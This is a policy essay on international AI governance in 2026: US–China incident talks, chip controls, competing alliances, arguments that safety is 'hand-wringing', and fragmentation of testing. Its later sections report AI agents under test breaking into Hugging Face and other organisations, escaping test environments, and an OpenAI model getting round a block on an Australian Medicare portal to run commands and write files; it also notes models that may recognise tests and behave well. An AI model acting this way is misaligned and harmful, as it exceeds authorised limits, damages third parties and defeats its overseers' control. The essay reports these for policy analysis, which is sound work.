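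Even a person who confirms each strike may have little real control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to decide faster than their opponents. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless there are clear limits. He says researchers have produced few concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or widens a war. Until they do, negotiators won't know which decisions most need a human.

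Compliance would be difficult to check whatever the definition. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether an officer or a program chose the target. Each side would have to rely on intelligence, on the other's published doctrine, or on inspections of command systems that neither is likely to allow. The rule could still do some good without checks, because both armies have their own reasons to avoid starting a war by accident, but compliance would depend more on those reasons than on the promise.

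### Chip controls and the next meeting

The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met. The new measures cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese customers were ordering few of them. He also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

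Xi went ahead with the meeting despite these measures. Spying allegations surrounding Nvidia did not stop the talks either. China's foreign ministry called the allegations groundless, and Bessent said they did not come up. This suggests that both governments can now keep the incident channel separate from their rivalry over chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks on AI. If Chan is right, a Chinese breakthrough could make Washington less willing to talk, even though the two countries would need a channel more.

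The restrictions limit what the dialogue can achieve. Officials can pass on a warning without revealing anything about their chips, but a serious exchange on testing would require them to discuss what their models can do. China has reason to fear that Washington would use the answers to decide what to restrict next. American officials worry that explaining how they found a dangerous ability would help a rival build it. Chan thinks a grand bargain or an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

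Trump and Xi will probably meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. About two weeks before the summit, Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The United States is the host and does not want the G20 to take up AI, so any progress on AI is more likely to come from talks between the two governments than from the summit's declaration. An agreed definition of an incident, or a named office in each government, would be more useful than another statement of principle.

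### What the Chinese and American groups offer

Each power also leads a group of states. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had 29 signatories in July 2026. The US-led Pax Silica has grown from six governments in December 2025 to 24 signatories. Together they have at most 53 signatories, so at least 140 of the UN's 193 members, nearly three-quarters, belong to neither group. Most states therefore seem undecided rather than divided between two blocs.

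The table sets these groups beside two others that neither power leads.

| Group | Who leads it | What members can expect | Connection with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | China | Help with technology and skills; a voice in AI governance | Safety and control appear in the accompanying action plan |
| Pax Silica | United States | A place in a protected supply chain for AI | Security of technology, energy and computer networks |
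| Paris Declaration | No single state | Shared findings from model evaluations | Misuse, misalignment and loss of control |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | South-East Asian governments | Shared expertise in a region with few specialists | Safe use and testing of AI |

WAICO's appeal is clearest for poorer countries, because China is offering what many governments ask for. When China's premier, Li Qiang, announced the plan in July 2025, he offered to share Chinese experience and products, above all with developing countries. A year later, governments told the UN that capacity-building was their first priority. A ministry that can't afford American models may find a free Chinese one more useful than attending a conference on loss of control.

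WAICO was still only a proposal in June, so it has had little time to do safety work. Its members could gain from Chinese expertise if the organisation drew on the researchers at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab who helped write the Singapore Consensus. It could train officials to test the open models that poorer countries are most likely to use. But if its training followed China's rules, new regulators might learn to check models for forbidden content before they learned to check whether models help with cyberattacks.

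Pax Silica offers its members a secure position in the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and computer networks. Some of this matters for safety, because a thief who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and an attack on a data centre can interrupt services people depend on. But the group's purpose is to protect AI from adversaries, not to prevent harm from AI itself, so a country could meet every Pax Silica standard and still host a model that helps users make a pathogen.

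The nine partners that signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States may also get less than they hoped for. On 20 November, five days after the signing, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, and KJZZ reports that he announced penalties for companies that try. If the administration carries this out, the partners will supply minerals and equipment to an industry whose largest facilities are all in the United States. The new chip restrictions may also force data centres in these and other countries to turn away some Chinese customers who rent computing power.

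The two groups therefore compete for members' loyalty and business, but hardly at all over safety. A state in WAICO can still take part in joint model tests, and a state in Pax Silica can still report an incident to a Chinese counterpart. The danger is that a government will come to see those contacts as disloyal. Guo's ministry has already objected to closed and exclusive groupings, and Kratsios suspects international arrangements of being a "globalist scheme of control". Neither objection rules out cooperation on safety, but a cautious official in a third country might decide it is too risky.

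### The case for middle powers

Middle powers are states such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which have money and expertise but can't match the United States or China in AI. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, argued in January 2026 that such countries have to act together because the great powers can dictate terms to each of them separately. In the September dispute over UK AISI's access to American models, for example, Britain had to lobby the White House by itself to keep seeing new models, though it has perhaps the best testing institute in the world.

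Together these countries have more to bargain with. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and Japanese and South Korean companies supply important materials and memory. The EU, Britain, Japan and Canada are also rich markets that American developers want to sell to. If all four accepted one another's tests, developers would have a reason to cooperate, because they could submit a model once instead of four times. A developer that refused would lose its customers in all four markets.

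The Paris Declaration shows that a small group without either superpower can agree on a more specific text than ninety governments can. It listed loss of control among the dangers, which no summit text had done since 2024. Leading American developers signed it although the US government did not, so the companies that matter may accept such a text.

Middle powers could also keep safety work going when policy changes in Washington or Beijing. The United States has already changed the purpose of its AI safety institute and left the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. A single government would find it harder to stop work that many governments fund jointly.

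South-East Asian leaders agreed in October 2025 to set up the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which applies the same idea in their region. The region has good reason to do its own testing because the safety institutes found that a model's safeguards vary with the language, and an American laboratory is unlikely to spend much time on Khmer or Lao. Singapore has led several of the institutes' joint tests and could teach its methods to neighbours with few specialists. If the network tested the same models in the region's main languages and published the results, developers everywhere would learn how well the safeguards work in those languages, which they probably don't know now.

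ASEAN works by consensus and cannot fine a developer, and none of its members builds frontier models. ASEAN's network can examine models with public weights without permission, but it would need American companies' consent to test the strongest closed models before release. Its members also differ greatly in wealth and have close ties to both the United States and China, so they may avoid any finding that embarrasses either country.

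Access is also the main weakness of the larger middle powers. They can't pressure a developer by threatening to close their markets if it isn't selling there, as Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1 showed.

Their bargaining power is also harder to use than it looks. If the Netherlands or Japan withheld equipment to get access for testers, Washington could respond with tariffs or restrict their chip supplies. Many of these countries rely on the United States for defence, and Britain and Japan take part in both Pax Silica and the Paris Declaration. These countries are more likely to succeed if they offer something American agencies want, such as warnings about flaws in American models. Britain probably regained its access this way, and a group of institutes could offer more such help than Britain can alone.

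### Whether only a crisis can bring progress

Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, argued in March 2026 that only a crisis would make rapid international progress on AI possible. Events that autumn give this argument some support. The White House and Beijing agreed on an incident channel after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into outside websites, and commentators cited those break-ins as a reason for such a channel. Trump's position moved from leaving AI "exactly where it is" to "joint guardrails" in about eight weeks. KJZZ notes that growing technology outages in the United States were causing him political trouble at the time.

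But the timing doesn't prove that the incidents caused the agreement. The leaders had already discussed AI in Beijing in May, and Biden and Xi had agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in 2024 without an AI disaster to prompt them. Officials often need a summit outcome to announce, and an AI channel was easier to agree on than a concession on tariffs or Taiwan. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make the relationship more stable in general. The AI channel would then be one part of a broader improvement in relations.

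The thesis also depends on what counts as a crisis. The incidents of 2026 alarmed governments but were far less serious than a pandemic or a war. If they count as a crisis, the thesis fits what happened, but some recent incident could then explain nearly any progress. If they don't, "only a crisis" is too strong, because the two governments reached an agreement without a crisis.

It is also doubtful that progress was rapid. The leaders agreed on wording within days, but the channel was still not working in mid-November and nobody had published a definition of an incident. Alarm seems to lead readily to announcements, but choosing contact points, agreeing on evidence and practising calls takes longer, and officials have to keep working on it after press attention fades.

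A crisis can drive countries apart too. In June, alarm about what Anthropic's models could do led Washington to shut out foreigners, including close allies. Bessent cites cyberattacks with Chinese models as a reason to stay ahead of China rather than cooperate with it. If an AI system did serious damage in the US or China and officials there blamed the other country, they would be more likely to restrict models and research than to share them. The best time to make the channel work is therefore before such an event, while the two governments can still discuss a hypothetical incident without blaming each other.

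## The argument that safety is hand-wringing

On 11 February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". People who think AI safety is losing its relevance often quote that line. Vance also gave reasons for it, including some good ones that people outside the Trump administration share.

### What Vance said in Paris

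Vance began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). His four main points were that American AI should remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, that AI should be free from ideological bias, and that it should create jobs for Americans. The line about hand-wringing comes from a passage on energy, and in the same sentence he said that the future would instead be won by building power plants and chip factories.

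He did name some dangers. He wanted to protect children from online predators, stop the theft of American AI and chips, and block authoritarian governments that use AI for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. Near the end he said that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

The day before, Vance had held a sword that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He compared AI to such weapons, which are dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. The comparison works for misuse, but a sword can't act by itself, as an AI system might. Vance blamed people or governments for every danger he named, and did not mention models that escape their operators' control.

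The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over the future of AI. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, praised Vance in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* for defending "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try a new technology without first asking permission. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed a "much-needed" move away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

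Between them, Vance and President Trump have made four claims against AI safety: that caution means giving up too much, that restraint helps rivals, that rules protect large companies, and that the worst dangers are speculative. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

### Whether caution costs too much

Vance said that restricting AI now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. Delaying AI does real harm, but the harm is hard to see. If a rule holds back a system that would have found a cancer drug, the patients who die in the meantime will never know that the drug might have saved them. But everyone can see the victims of a faulty system, and will blame the officials who allowed it. Officials therefore have a reason to be more cautious than the public interest requires.

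This view also has support outside Washington. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told the same summit that it was "a time for innovation and acceleration", although his government signed the summit's statement, which included a short paragraph on safety.

Fuelle and Lang reply that companies want certainty before they adopt AI, so testing and evaluation help adoption rather than hinder it. A hospital, for example, is more likely to let an AI agent handle patient records if someone independent has checked that the agent won't leak them.

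The cost of a rule also depends on whom it covers. Vance's example was the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which he said burdens small firms with endless compliance costs and leads some to block European users. But the GDPR covers almost any organisation that handles personal data, while California's law on frontier models puts its main duties on large developers. A start-up that uses a finished model to search for new drugs has no duties under the California law.

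Vance's argument is therefore strong against broad rules but weak against tests of a few very capable models. It is somewhat stronger when a test goes badly and the developer holds the model back, because users then go without its benefits during the delay, though that loss may be worth accepting.

### Whether restraint helps rivals

Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in September 2026, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that the United States must not fall behind, though he also wanted the government to be able to intervene if necessary.

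In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, explains why this argument is hard to escape. Companies can't slow down because delaying a model, spending heavily on safety or withholding a powerful ability may give their competitors an advantage. Governments face the same problem with other countries, because they see AI as an instrument of national power.

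Reddy calls this a collective action problem, in which everyone might be better off if all showed restraint, but nobody wants to do so alone. That is a reason to seek an agreement rather than to give up on safety. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI went to the UN in September to ask for oversight. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had managed shared dangers while they were still rivals. The difficulty would be checking what a rival does, as with Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI.

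The argument also relies on an inaccurate picture of China. Trump told CBS in November that China "has no guardrails", but China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. On 14 September 2026 it released a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which supports sharing risk information with other countries. Reddy adds that Chinese officials have discussed with companies whether to restrict foreign access to their most advanced models.

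How much a pause helps rivals depends on how long it lasts. UK AISI puts the gap between the strongest closed models and those with public weights at four to six months. If Chinese developers trail American ones by roughly that much, a two-week pause would use up about a tenth of the lead, and a six-month pause all of it. Rivalry is therefore a good argument against a long pause by one country alone, but a poor one against spending two weeks repairing a faulty test environment.

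### Whether rules protect large companies

Vance said that the companies demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those that already dominated the market. He said governments should ask whether a safety rule benefits the public or the company that wants it. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain, made a similar accusation in 2023, saying that large companies were stoking fear of AI to avoid competing with open models.

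A $2 million audit would barely affect a company with billions in revenue, but it may force a start-up to close. A licence requirement would be worse for start-ups, because established companies would know the officials and have the lawyers to deal with them.

Lawmakers can answer the charge that safety rules favour large companies by pointing to the thresholds that exempt small ones. The largest companies have also resisted some regulation. OpenAI opposed the stricter Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. A company that would profit from a warning may still be right about the danger.

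Vance's question also applies when there are no rules. The White House accord of September 2026 relies on what Trump calls "self-policing", and its six signatories are among the largest companies in the industry. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, argues that technology billionaires can't reliably police themselves, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Her example was Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, whom senators questioned on 3 December about an alleged affair with a suspected Chinese spy. His case concerns espionage and chips, so it is only indirect evidence about how companies test their models.

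The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers. That would include a newcomer that had just trained its first frontier model, and in that case Vance's objection is fair. Lawmakers could address it by subsidising the newcomer's audit rather than exempting its model, since how dangerous a model is doesn't depend on who built it.

### Whether the worst dangers are speculative

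Trump has gone further than Vance did in Paris. In September 2026 he called Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told him over the loudspeaker that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is a more formidable sceptic. He told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He thinks language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, can't reach human-level intelligence, and that plans to control superhuman ones are therefore premature.

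The sceptics are right that nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to the Associated Press. That is an informed person's judgment, and no experiment could show that one in four is a better estimate than one in four hundred. A government that acts on such numbers may also neglect harms it can already count, such as fraud.

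But a government doesn't need to accept Amodei's number to want tests. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster on that scale would justify tests that take a few weeks. The International AI Safety Report adds that if governments wait for clear evidence, they may get it too late to prevent the harm.

Trump's argument is weaker than LeCun's. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the people warning about AI had also predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* points out that climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are causing the warming. A bad climate forecast wouldn't tell us anything about AI anyway. Many of the warnings about AI come from people who build it and could lose money if governments restrict it.

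### Dropping safety or giving it another purpose

Safety can lose its standing when a government drops the work, as the United States did in January 2025 when Trump repealed the order under which developers reported their test results. Fuelle and Lang list more examples from the following months. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in March, and Texas removed every reference to high-risk systems from its own bill before passing it. In June, G7 leaders laid out a roadmap for adopting AI. By the middle of 2025, the prediction that safety would become irrelevant looked correct.

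A government can also keep some of the work and justify it differently. The three usual justifications are national security, better measurement, and trust in AI products. Britain and the United States chose security, the international network of safety institutes chose measurement, and India chose trust. Fuelle and Lang recommend trust, because it gives governments that mainly want AI adopted a reason to pay for testing. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, combined several of these justifications in September 2026. He told reporters he wanted to find the "sweet spot" between encouraging AI and ensuring its safe use, Business Standard reports.

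The new justification helps to decide which risks officials continue to work on. The table gives the likely result for each.

| Risk | Justified as security | Justified as measurement | Justified as trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks or weapons | Stays, as the main concern | Stays where good tests exist | Mostly falls out |
| Loss of control | Stays if officials see it as a security threat | Stays, though the tests are immature | Stays if an agent could harm its own user |
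| Discrimination and privacy | Falls out | Stays if someone pays for the tests | Stays |
| Concentration of power | Mostly falls out | Falls out | Falls out |

Customer trust is a poor justification for safety work on weapons, because the victims would seldom be the customers. A bank that buys a model wants to know whether it answers correctly and keeps data confidential, but has little reason to pay for a test of whether the model would help a stranger make a pathogen. If governments leave testing to customer demand, developers will tend to neglect the tests that matter most for everyone else.

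Justifying those tests on security grounds preserves them but tends to make them secret. In September 2026 the White House had still not published its framework for testing frontier models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Researchers can't find flaws in a method they haven't seen, and a foreign institute can't compare its results with the American ones.

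Loss of control has survived as a policy concern better than Vance's speech suggested it would. UK AISI still studies it under the heading of security. In the United States, the companies in the White House accord agreed on 3 December to announce controls that monitor "the alignment of models". The controls should stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement reported by CNA. They address a narrow version of the problem, since a model could deceive its developer without entering any outside system. But they are close to what safety researchers had been asking for, and they reached American policy as computer security.

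Concern about discrimination by AI systems has fared worse. When Vance spoke of "bias" in Paris, he meant political bias, and his example was an image generator that depicted George Washington as black. He didn't discuss the older concern that an AI system might reject job applicants because of their race or sex. The same month, Britain removed bias from the topics its institute works on.

Official safety work hardly covered concentration of power to begin with. In his last address to the General Assembly, Guterres warned of an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a few companies and individuals. An institute that tests models for dangerous abilities can't do much about this transfer, however good its tests are.

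### The incidents of 2026

Incidents during testing soon challenged the claim that the dangers were speculative. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

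At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI model had got into files on a government website without permission, according to Business Standard. Reddy also names Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies whose agents escaped their test environments and entered other people's systems.

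These incidents showed that models can take harmful actions that nobody asked for, outside the systems their developers meant to confine them to. Before July, people who warned of this had to rely mainly on laboratory experiments. The incidents were still far from the extinction that Trump mocked. None of the reports describes deaths, and the models didn't take over anything for long.

The companies responded by pausing some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had halted part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after another agent got past the limits on its internet access. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had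 not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These pauses count against the claim that companies talk about safety only to burden their competitors, because a company that stops training sets itself back while its rivals carry on. But the pauses were partial and short, and OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Some may also have made commercial sense, since a second break-in like the one at Hugging Face could have driven away OpenAI's customers and led to lawsuits.

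### Whether the incidents were only engineering failures

Reddy offers a less alarming interpretation in the Indian Express. He attributes the break-ins to poorly designed test environments, which let increasingly capable agents do things they weren't supposed to do. He thinks governments can cooperate on this without agreeing about superintelligence or loss of control. LeCun's view that language models can't reach human-level intelligence supports a similar interpretation. If he is right, an escape from a test reveals a security hole to fix rather than an early sign of machines beyond human control.

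Good evidence supports this interpretation. Anthropic said its tests had been misconfigured, and UK AISI resumed most of its work once it had tightened its controls on internet access. A well-built test environment would have stopped many of these agents whatever they were trying to do.

The model mattered as well as the environment. In Anthropic's replays of the GitHub incident, Mythos 5 launched the attack far more often than three other models did. The environment was equally faulty for all four, so most of that difference must have come from the models.

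The engineering interpretation is also a weak argument against safety work, because much of that work is engineering. A plane crash caused by a badly designed valve, for example, is both an engineering failure and a safety failure. According to Report, the scientists' open letter of October asked developers to adopt strict containment standards immediately. Reddy similarly proposes common methods for checking test environments and agreement on which incidents developers must report. People who disagree about superintelligence can therefore support the same measures.

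They may disagree later about whether better containment will still be enough. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told the Associated Press that as models grow more powerful, they are becoming harder to oversee and their behaviour harder to understand. If she is right, test environments that can contain this year's models may fail with next year's.

### How Trump's language changed

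The incidents didn't soften Trump's language at first. In mid-September Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. Trump replied that all the United States needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

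On 22 September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Gulf News reports that the leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, though neither the United States nor China had joined them. Trump said his government would watch AI closely through the Justice Department and lead the world "safely and responsibly", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

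By November Trump sounded different. In an interview broadcast on 8 November, he told CBS's *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). He also said he would work with Democrats on AI safety. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it" (Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). The next day he announced "joint guardrails" with China.

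The change was smaller than it sounded. In Shenzhen, Trump still opposed any form of "globalist regulation". Lautier reports in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that in the CBS interview he said the risk was less real than people claimed and that the Justice Department could manage it. He added that he had told the head of one large AI company to be ready to go to prison. He also gave the Justice Department as his answer at the UN in September. The threat of prosecution after a model has done damage may make executives more careful, but it doesn't require companies to test a model before release.

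Lautier notes that in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He concludes that Trump accepts only guardrails that haven't been written yet. This is harsh, since the September accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but none of it is binding.

The reason for the softer tone is unclear. The incidents may have contributed, but Trump called the danger a hoax two months after the Hugging Face attack. The election on 3 November explains the change at least as well. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Five days after the election, when he knew he would soon need Democratic votes to pass any law, Trump told CBS that he would work with Democrats.

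### What the public wants

More than half of American voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The poll is cited by Lau and colleagues, who see in it a mandate for Congress to deal with AI. But the question combined two subjects, and many people dislike data centres because of electricity bills or noise. The poll shows that AI matters to voters, but not how many worry about dangerous models.

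Surveys in other countries also find more worry than enthusiasm. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest were equally concerned and excited. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans.

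Demand for rules seems to be widespread too. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed people in 47 countries for a study published in 2025, and 70 per cent said AI needs regulation. Respondents especially wanted laws against AI-generated misinformation, so by "regulation" they meant much more than tests of frontier models.

Both surveys took place before the incidents of 2026, and people who tell a pollster they want rules may not accept slower or more expensive products in return. Even so, politicians who dismiss safety can't claim that the public agrees with them. Vance's objection to "excessive" regulation fits these results better than Trump's "hoax" claim, because people can want rules and still think some existing ones go too far.

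### Changes in rules, money and staff

Speeches have been a poor guide to what the American government does about AI. The table compares some of the administration's statements with its actions at about the same time.

| Date | Words | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Vance dismisses "hand-wringing about safety" | Has ended compulsory reporting of test results; keeps the testing institute |
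| September 2026 | Trump calls the danger a "hoax" and global rules a "globalist scheme" | Signs a voluntary accord with six companies; agrees to talks on AI with China |
| October 2026 | A federal task force says companies must disclose incidents | Publishes voluntary practices for handling them |
| November 2026 | Trump doesn't "mind guardrails" | Tightens controls on chips for China; adopts no binding safety rule |
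| December 2026 | The White House announces companies' safety commitments | Sets dates for auditors and internal controls, without penalties |

The administration signed its main AI agreements in the same month that Trump used his most dismissive language, and his friendlier words in November didn't lead to a binding rule. Some of his announcements aren't yet policy. When he said on 20 November that he would stop American companies from building data centres abroad, he admitted he hadn't discussed it with his advisers, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

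Elsewhere, binding rules on frontier models increased after Vance's speech, as laws took effect in the EU, South Korea and California. Vance had urged foreign governments not to regulate American technology companies more tightly, but some of the most important new duties came from American states. The pressure may have helped keep the state laws from including the Seoul pledge's commitment not to develop or deploy models whose risks can't be kept within set limits, though California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill before Trump took office.

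Money and staff are harder to track. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became UK AISI. Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million for its first year, so it was small even when the government spoke in favour of safety. Business Standard described UK AISI in September 2026 as the best-funded government AI body in the world, so the change of name to "Security" didn't mean Britain had abandoned the institute.

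In Washington, the Treasury and the security agencies now lead on frontier models, but it is less clear whether budgets have shifted too. Reuters reported that the American delegation to the Paris summit would include nobody from the US safety institute. If the agencies now in charge have hired people to test models, counting the institute's staff would understate how much testing the government does. Their work is also harder for outsiders to see, so a real cut in their safety testing could go unnoticed.

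Congress could change the rules in 2027. The Associated Press expects Democrats to get some help from sceptical Republicans, but notes that legislation moves slowly and that Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry. Democrats also haven't agreed on how to proceed. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose it to protect their own authority. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster, since Democrats also gained six governorships and will hold 30.

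## What a split would do to safety work

If countries' testers, laws and incident reports stop working together, AI could become less safe even if governments care about safety as much as ever. Fragmentation could cause this in five ways. Safety institutes might duplicate one another's tests and produce results that can't be compared. Governments might deny foreign evaluators access to models. A country might never learn of an incident that harmed it. Developers might move to places with weaker rules. And distrust might convince governments and companies that restraint only helps their rivals. The evidence is strongest for countries not learning of incidents and weakest for developers moving.

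### Tests that nobody can compare

When governments stop sharing methods, each institute has to write its own test questions, build its own simulated networks and train its own reviewers. Specialists spend months rebuilding what already exists abroad when they could be looking for new dangers. If two institutes then reach opposite verdicts on a model, neither can easily tell whether the difference comes from the model or the test. Similarly, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that organisations that each perfect an emergency plan alone may duplicate work, write incompatible procedures and leave gaps that nobody covers.

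An example with invented numbers shows how much work sharing could save. Suppose five institutes each want to test the same three models for one hazard. Building a set of tests takes one specialist six months, and running it takes another month per model. An institute working alone needs 6 + 3 = 9 months of specialist work, so the five together need 45. If they build only two sets between them, run each on all three models, and share the tests and results, they need 2 × 9 = 18.

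If each suite misses the hazard with probability 0.2, independently of the others, then two suites both miss it with probability 0.2² = 0.04, and five all miss it with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Total cost in evaluator-months | Chance that a given government misses the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Five suites, results kept secret | 45 | 0.2 |
| One suite, results shared | 9 | 0.2 |
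| Two suites, results shared | 18 | 0.04 |
| Five suites, results shared | 45 | 0.00032 |

Five institutes that keep their results secret do as much work as five that share them, but governments lose most of the benefit of having several institutes. Each government sees only its own institute's result, so it still misses the hazard one time in five. On average, one of the five governments would not know about a danger that the other four had found.

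In practice, suites are unlikely to fail independently. Suppose half of each suite's failures come from a weakness they all share, such as a model that recognises it is being tested and behaves well. That weakness makes all the suites miss the hazard together with probability 0.1, however many there are. Two suites both miss it with probability about 0.11 and five with about 0.10, so the last three add very little. Institutes gain most from sharing when their methods differ, for example when one hires experts to attack the model and another studies its internal workings.

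More suites also mean more false alarms. If five suites each independently have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, the chance that at least one will flag it is 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23). Institutes that share results need a way to settle disagreements between suites, or developers will have a good excuse to ignore the results.

### Evaluators and defenders without access

If a government keeps a model from foreign evaluators, the developer loses some of its outside testers. Flaws they would have found stay in the model until users or attackers find them. In the example, if one of the two institutes sharing findings loses access, the chance of missing the hazard rises from 0.04 to 0.2. People in the country that imposed the restriction also bear this risk, because they use the model too. Washington's block on foreigners in June 2026 and the September dispute over UK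 AISI's access show how quickly a government can cut off access. Both ended within weeks, and there is no public evidence that a dangerous flaw went undetected because of them.

Closure could also take tools away from people who defend computer networks. In July, American models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an American company. When it tried to analyse the attack with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the models' safeguards blocked the work, according to Information Age. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, to contain the attack. Later that month, Nvidia and other large technology companies urged US policymakers not to ban open-source models, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. A ban could deny defenders such models, though attackers can use them too.

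Defenders in different countries depend on one another because hospitals, banks and water plants around the world run much of the same software. In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories warn that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread within months, leaving limited time to fix old weaknesses first. If a team finds a flaw in widely used software and tells only its own government, users in other countries remain exposed.

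### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model was supposed to use published statistics.

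On 18 June the model tried to get non-public data from an Australian health institute and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked access to some of the information, but the model found a way round the block. It ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called the incident possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

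The government's systems did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI found it only because the company reviewed its earlier training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, and on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived.

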